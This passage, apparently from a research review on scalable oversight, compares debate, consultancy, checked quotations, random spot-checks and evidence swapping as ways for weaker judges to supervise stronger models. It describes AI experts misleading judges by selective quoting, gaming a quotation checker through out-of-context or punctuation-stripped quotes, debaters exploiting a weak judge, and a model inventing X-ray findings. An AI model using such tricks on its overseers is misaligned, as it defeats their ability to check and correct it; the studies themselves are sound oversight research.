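consistency = log[P(a | review, e) / P(not a | review, e)] − log[P(a | review) / P(not a | review)]

Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.80 from the review alone. If the explanation raises this to 0.90, the score is log 9 − log 4, or about 0.81. If it lowers the probability to 0.70, the score is about −0.54, and the explanation weakens the prediction it is meant to support. By this measure, 62 to 86 percent of explanations from versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 were inconsistent.

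Zhao and Daumé had each model write 80 explanations per prediction, then used DPO to favour those in the top tenth by consistency over those in the bottom tenth. Consistency improved by 43.1 to 292.3 percent. To test whether the explanations had also become more faithful, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions, with the explanations as extra training material. The second model's predictions on new reviews improved by 1.5 to 9.7 percent. The gain is modest, and imitation is only a proxy for faithfulness, but the result suggests that preference training can improve explanations when they are ranked by something other than how convincing they are.

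A consistent explanation isn't necessarily grounded. An explanation could say a review is deceptive because it gives no details of the room, and make the model much more likely to reach that verdict, even if the review describes the room at length. GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray would probably also score well on consistency, because its invented findings support its conclusion.

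## Overseeing a stronger model when the evidence is hidden from the judge

A judge cannot tell from a consistent explanation alone that its findings are invented, so the judge needs some access to the evidence. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a model that knows more, have tested several ways to provide that access.

### One expert and a judge who can't look

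In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) use the term "consultancy" for a format in which one expert argues for an answer and a judge who hasn't read the source decides whether to believe that answer. The judge can ask questions. The expert argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers in front of the same judge.

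Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF. Someone who scores one model's rationale without seeing the image or passage is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, since all they know about the evidence comes from the model they are judging. But unlike a consultancy judge, a rater usually can't question the model, and an ordinary model doesn't argue for a wrong answer half of the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) test a closer match to RLHF, which they call "propaganda", where the judge reads a single argument for one answer and reports how likely that answer is.

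Researchers hide the source text from the judge to study whether people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. Hiding the text creates a similar knowledge gap between the model and the judge, but the researchers still know the correct answers, so they can score the judge's decisions.

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers picked science-fiction stories because general knowledge is little help with invented events. In Michael and colleagues' study, the stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and in 91 percent of debates the judge began with almost no preference, giving each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being right. The researchers also picked questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that people with unlimited time got right. The judge chose between the right answer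 and the most tempting wrong one.

### Accuracy in each format

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them university debaters, take turns as experts and judges. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the expert. The judge decided when to end each session.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as experts, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Sessions had three rounds and the same total word limit in both formats. The judges were 21 people and, separately, language models.

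| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 experts, human judges | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

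Some of these figures are estimates, and others come from different sets of questions. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges alone, so the figure of about 50 percent reflects the judges' starting beliefs. They estimated the 92.5 percent ceiling from the debaters' opinions of the official answers. The 89 percent comes from earlier readers of a slightly harder set of questions, and the 60 percent from a separate set of 24 questions.

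Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. The ten-point lead with human experts has a p-value of 0.04, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy months after they began collecting debates, with a different mix of participants. Khan and colleagues' result with human judges is stronger, with p-values of 0.001 when the judges only read transcripts and 0.048 when they could also ask questions.

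Right and wrong cases are equally common in consultancy, so the rate at which a judge accepts right cases exceeds the rate for wrong ones by 2 × accuracy − 1. This difference is 48 percentage points for the judges of human consultants, 56 for Khan and colleagues' human judges, and only 8 for the AI judge. People without the source therefore favored right cases by a wide margin, but a program checked the quotations for them, and raters of ordinary rationales don't have that help.

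Michael and colleagues' judges were right more often than not when they questioned a human consultant, but on average they would have scored higher by declaring fifty-fifty at the start. A judge's score was log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Declaring fifty-fifty at the start scores −1, while giving the right answer a probability of 5 percent scores −4.3. Judges averaged −1.24 with a human consultant and −0.89 in debates between people.

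Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as the experts get better at winning approval, which preference training rewards. As the researchers sampled more versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, the AI judge's accuracy fell in consultancy and rose in debate. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from this selection than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

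*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the expert and four language models as judges. Three tasks had an article hidden from the judge. On these, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the article. Debate came next, ahead of consultancy and answering alone, except that the weakest judge, Gemma7B, did no better with a debate than alone. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

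They also tested open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it thinks is right. On the tasks with a hidden article, the expert chose correctly 88 percent of the time, and the judges agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With open debate, judges were less accurate overall on these tasks but much better at noticing when the expert had chosen the wrong answer.

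High accuracy can therefore be a misleading goal. A judge who believed everything would have been right 88 percent of the time in open consultancy, but would have rewarded the model equally for right and wrong answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make this objection to earlier debate experiments and propose measuring how much more reward an expert gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. They also call random consultancy a weak baseline, because its judges hear only the wrong side half of the time, so debate, which presents both sides, will naturally beat it.

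Their own small experiment used 100 arithmetic problems. Some of the experts had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate rewarded the truth most. Consultancy did worse than propaganda, and they suggest this is because talking to the expert makes a judge easier to manipulate. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges became more accurate in consultancy as the number of rounds increased.

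### What a checked quotation proves

The experts in the hidden-text experiments could back up their arguments with quotations that the judge knew to be real. In Khan and colleagues' version, the check works as follows:

1. The expert puts markers around any words it presents as a quotation.
2. A program removes the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story.
3. It searches the story for exactly that string of words.
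4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation as verified. Otherwise it labels it as unverified.
5. The judge sees the labels, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The program ignores quotations without markers, so they reach the judge with no label. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction.

A verified label proves only that the quoted words occur in the story in that order. The quote may not be representative of the rest of the story, or even mean what it appears to mean. Suppose a character says, "I never believed that the captain was guilty." An expert could quote "the captain was guilty" and get a verified label. Because the program strips punctuation, an expert could also quote the question "The captain was guilty?" as a statement and have it verified.

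Even so, when Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge quotations only, arguments only, or both, it was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. This held in both debate and consultancy. Free text gave the expert with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Most rationales that people rate in preference training are free text without checked quotations, as in the arguments-only condition. Khan and colleagues expect that if quotations weren't checked, an expert could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

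### How consultants hid the evidence

Dishonest human consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40 percent of the time, using plenty of real quotations from the story. Human consultants quoted about 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together.

In 52 percent of the roughly 25 wrong judgements in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. That is a small sample, but Khan and colleagues found the same cause in 74 percent of their consultancy mistakes. Their AI consultants chose passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get it, and honest and dishonest consultants can both reply that there isn't any.

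GPT-4 was much worse at misleading judges in 2023. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives judges a strong clue, whereas they may never stop doubting an honest expert. They also say that GPT-4's honesty training may have made it worse at misleading judges, so the result offers little reassurance about more persuasive models.

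In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage if it finds it. In both studies' debates, the most common cause of mistakes was that the honest side used its evidence badly, which accounted for 46 percent of mistakes with human debaters and 67 percent with AI debaters. In a quarter of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had hastily stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

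### Why results were mixed when nothing was hidden

When the judge has the same information as the experts, debate loses much of its advantage. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 debated questions from ten public benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the judge did worse than GPT-4 without a debate.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the effect of debate on mathematics, logic and science questions depended on the judge. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was when answering alone, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma7B less accurate. On questions about images that both the judge and the experts could see, debate made no significant difference, but consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, made the judge significantly less accurate than answering alone.

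Any genuine quotation from a hidden story gives the judge new information, but when the judge can see the whole problem, the experts can help only by reasoning better than the judge, who still has to follow that reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. Models trained to be honest may also give up when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the debate less informative about how well a determined liar would do.

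Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, conclude that hiding the source from the judge is a poor stand-in for a gap in ability. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the exact point in dispute, and either can adopt the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. The method assumes that the models are honest and that at least one of them has relevant information, since two models that never received an X-ray could easily agree that the chest is normal.

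### People and weaker models as judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects opinions that judges already hold, as judges outside the laboratory usually do. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant picked a statement from a pair, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 for one or both sides, and picked again. Claude knew more than the participants but had no source hidden from them. The study included 507 people across five conditions.

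Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. The paper's title overstates these results. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance, and 57.6 percent is not clearly above guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, so part of the rise may be a drift back towards 50 percent. A separate group that read debates before discussing them also improved, from 52 to 63 percent, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Further support comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percent among people with existing views on COVID-19 and climate change.

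Weaker language models gave mixed results as judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent accuracy after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of these models already knew the answers to most of the questions, so debates had less room to improve their accuracy than people's, and a good argument for the wrong side could lower it more.

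When Carro and colleagues told the models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate again affected them differently. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. A developer who replaces human judges with models can't assume that debate will correct the models' mistakes.

All of these studies use debate to help a judge rather than to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies that did train models. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models given standard training on AI feedback.

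### Reward labels when the judge sees the problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a judge label answers as right or wrong for use in training. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed, and why. Neither had to defend a position it didn't hold.

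The metric was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The table shows how it changed when a critic joined the proposer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
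| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the faulty reasoning behind it.

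Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion. Both conditions failed together and there were only five pairs, so the study can't show which matters more.

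Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit without the extra rounds. That suits developers who need many labels. But the benefit depends on the judge being able to check the critic's claims. If the critique is that an X-ray shows no opacity and the judge doesn't have the X-ray, the judge only gains a second claim that can't be checked.

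### Checking a case without seeing how the model reached it

A judge who can test a model's answer may not need to know how the model arrived at it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person with limited time can test an answer. They borrow from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

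The model makes a claim, which then stays fixed. In each round, the person picks something to check and rejects the claim if the check fails. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and reject it if they run out of rounds first.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has J requirements, such as a speaker being free at a given hour, and the organiser can check each against fixed records. If there is a conflict, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, however persuasive the model is, because the model can't influence which requirement the organiser picks.

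This works better when errors are more common. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements and the organiser checks ten of them at random. If the schedule violates five requirements, the organiser has only a 1.6 percent chance of missing all five, but if it violates just one, the chance of missing it is 50 percent.

Some tasks allow better tests. To check that the product of two matrices A and B is C, a person can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. If any number in C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five tests, each with a new random list, miss the error at most about 3 percent of the time. Nobody has an equivalent test for a description of a photograph, where one invented detail leaves the other details unchanged.

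Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, because people make mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, and the model always responds adequately, a true claim has at least a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, chance of surviving ten checks. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on the chances of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one, but whoever applies them has to supply the error rates of the individual checks. They tested the approach only with language models in both roles, and the accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some models and tasks but not others.

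### Five forms of access compared

| What the judge gets | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | Contradictions, and claims the judge knows to be false | Invented evidence that fits the answer | Very little |
| Checked quotations | Invented or altered quotations | Quotations out of context, and passages the model left out | An automatic search, plus a second model if an opponent is to look for omissions |
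| The full evidence | False claims about the evidence | True claims that the model guessed, and errors the judge lacks the time or skill to find | Reading time, and often an expert |
| The evidence for a random sample of claims or answers | Common errors, at a rate that can be calculated | Rare errors | A share of the cost of full checking, which rises as errors get rarer |
| The model's answer with the evidence removed or swapped | Answers that don't depend on the evidence | Misread evidence, and explanations that don't match how the model got its answer | At least one extra run, plus a suitable substitute for a swap |

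Showing the judge the full evidence and swapping the model's evidence each catch errors that the other misses. GPT-5's invented report would pass a radiologist's check against a healthy chest X-ray, but getting the same report for a diseased chest would show that it was invented. A model whose reports change with every swap may still be misreading each image, which only someone who looks at the images can detect. Removing the evidence is easier than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret.

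If the model can't predict which answers a judge will check, random checks affect how it behaves on all of them, an advantage the table doesn't show. That effect is why checking just over 30 percent of answers was enough in the earlier example with invented numbers.

### When nobody can check everything

Judges are least likely to have access to all the evidence where oversight matters most. The evidence may be millions of lines of code or a whole scientific literature, and a judge who had all of it might still not understand it. The doctors who read chest X-rays alongside an AI could see the images and still accepted some of its mistakes. Khan and colleagues add that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from its training, which it can't quote from any source.

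Checking only part of the evidence can still be enough for many purposes. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84 percent accuracy in debates that revealed an average of 3.5 percent of the story. The two debaters searched the story, and each had a reason to find what the other had left out. Random checks can also limit how often a false claim is accepted, and they don't require anyone to read the whole case.

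These successes relied on a link to the evidence that the experts couldn't tamper with. For stories, that link was an exact word search, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising far more capable systems would have such a tool. For images, a program could verify that a crop comes from the original, much as it verifies a quotation. The judge would still have to interpret the crop while knowing nothing about the rest of the image. An opponent could show another crop, but a judge who can't read X-rays may not be able to tell which one matters.

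Dividing a long argument into small steps doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Swapping the evidence lets the judge rely less on expertise. A judge who can't read scans can still see that a model wrote the same report about two different patients. But if the reports differ, someone who can read the scans still has to decide whether the differences match them.
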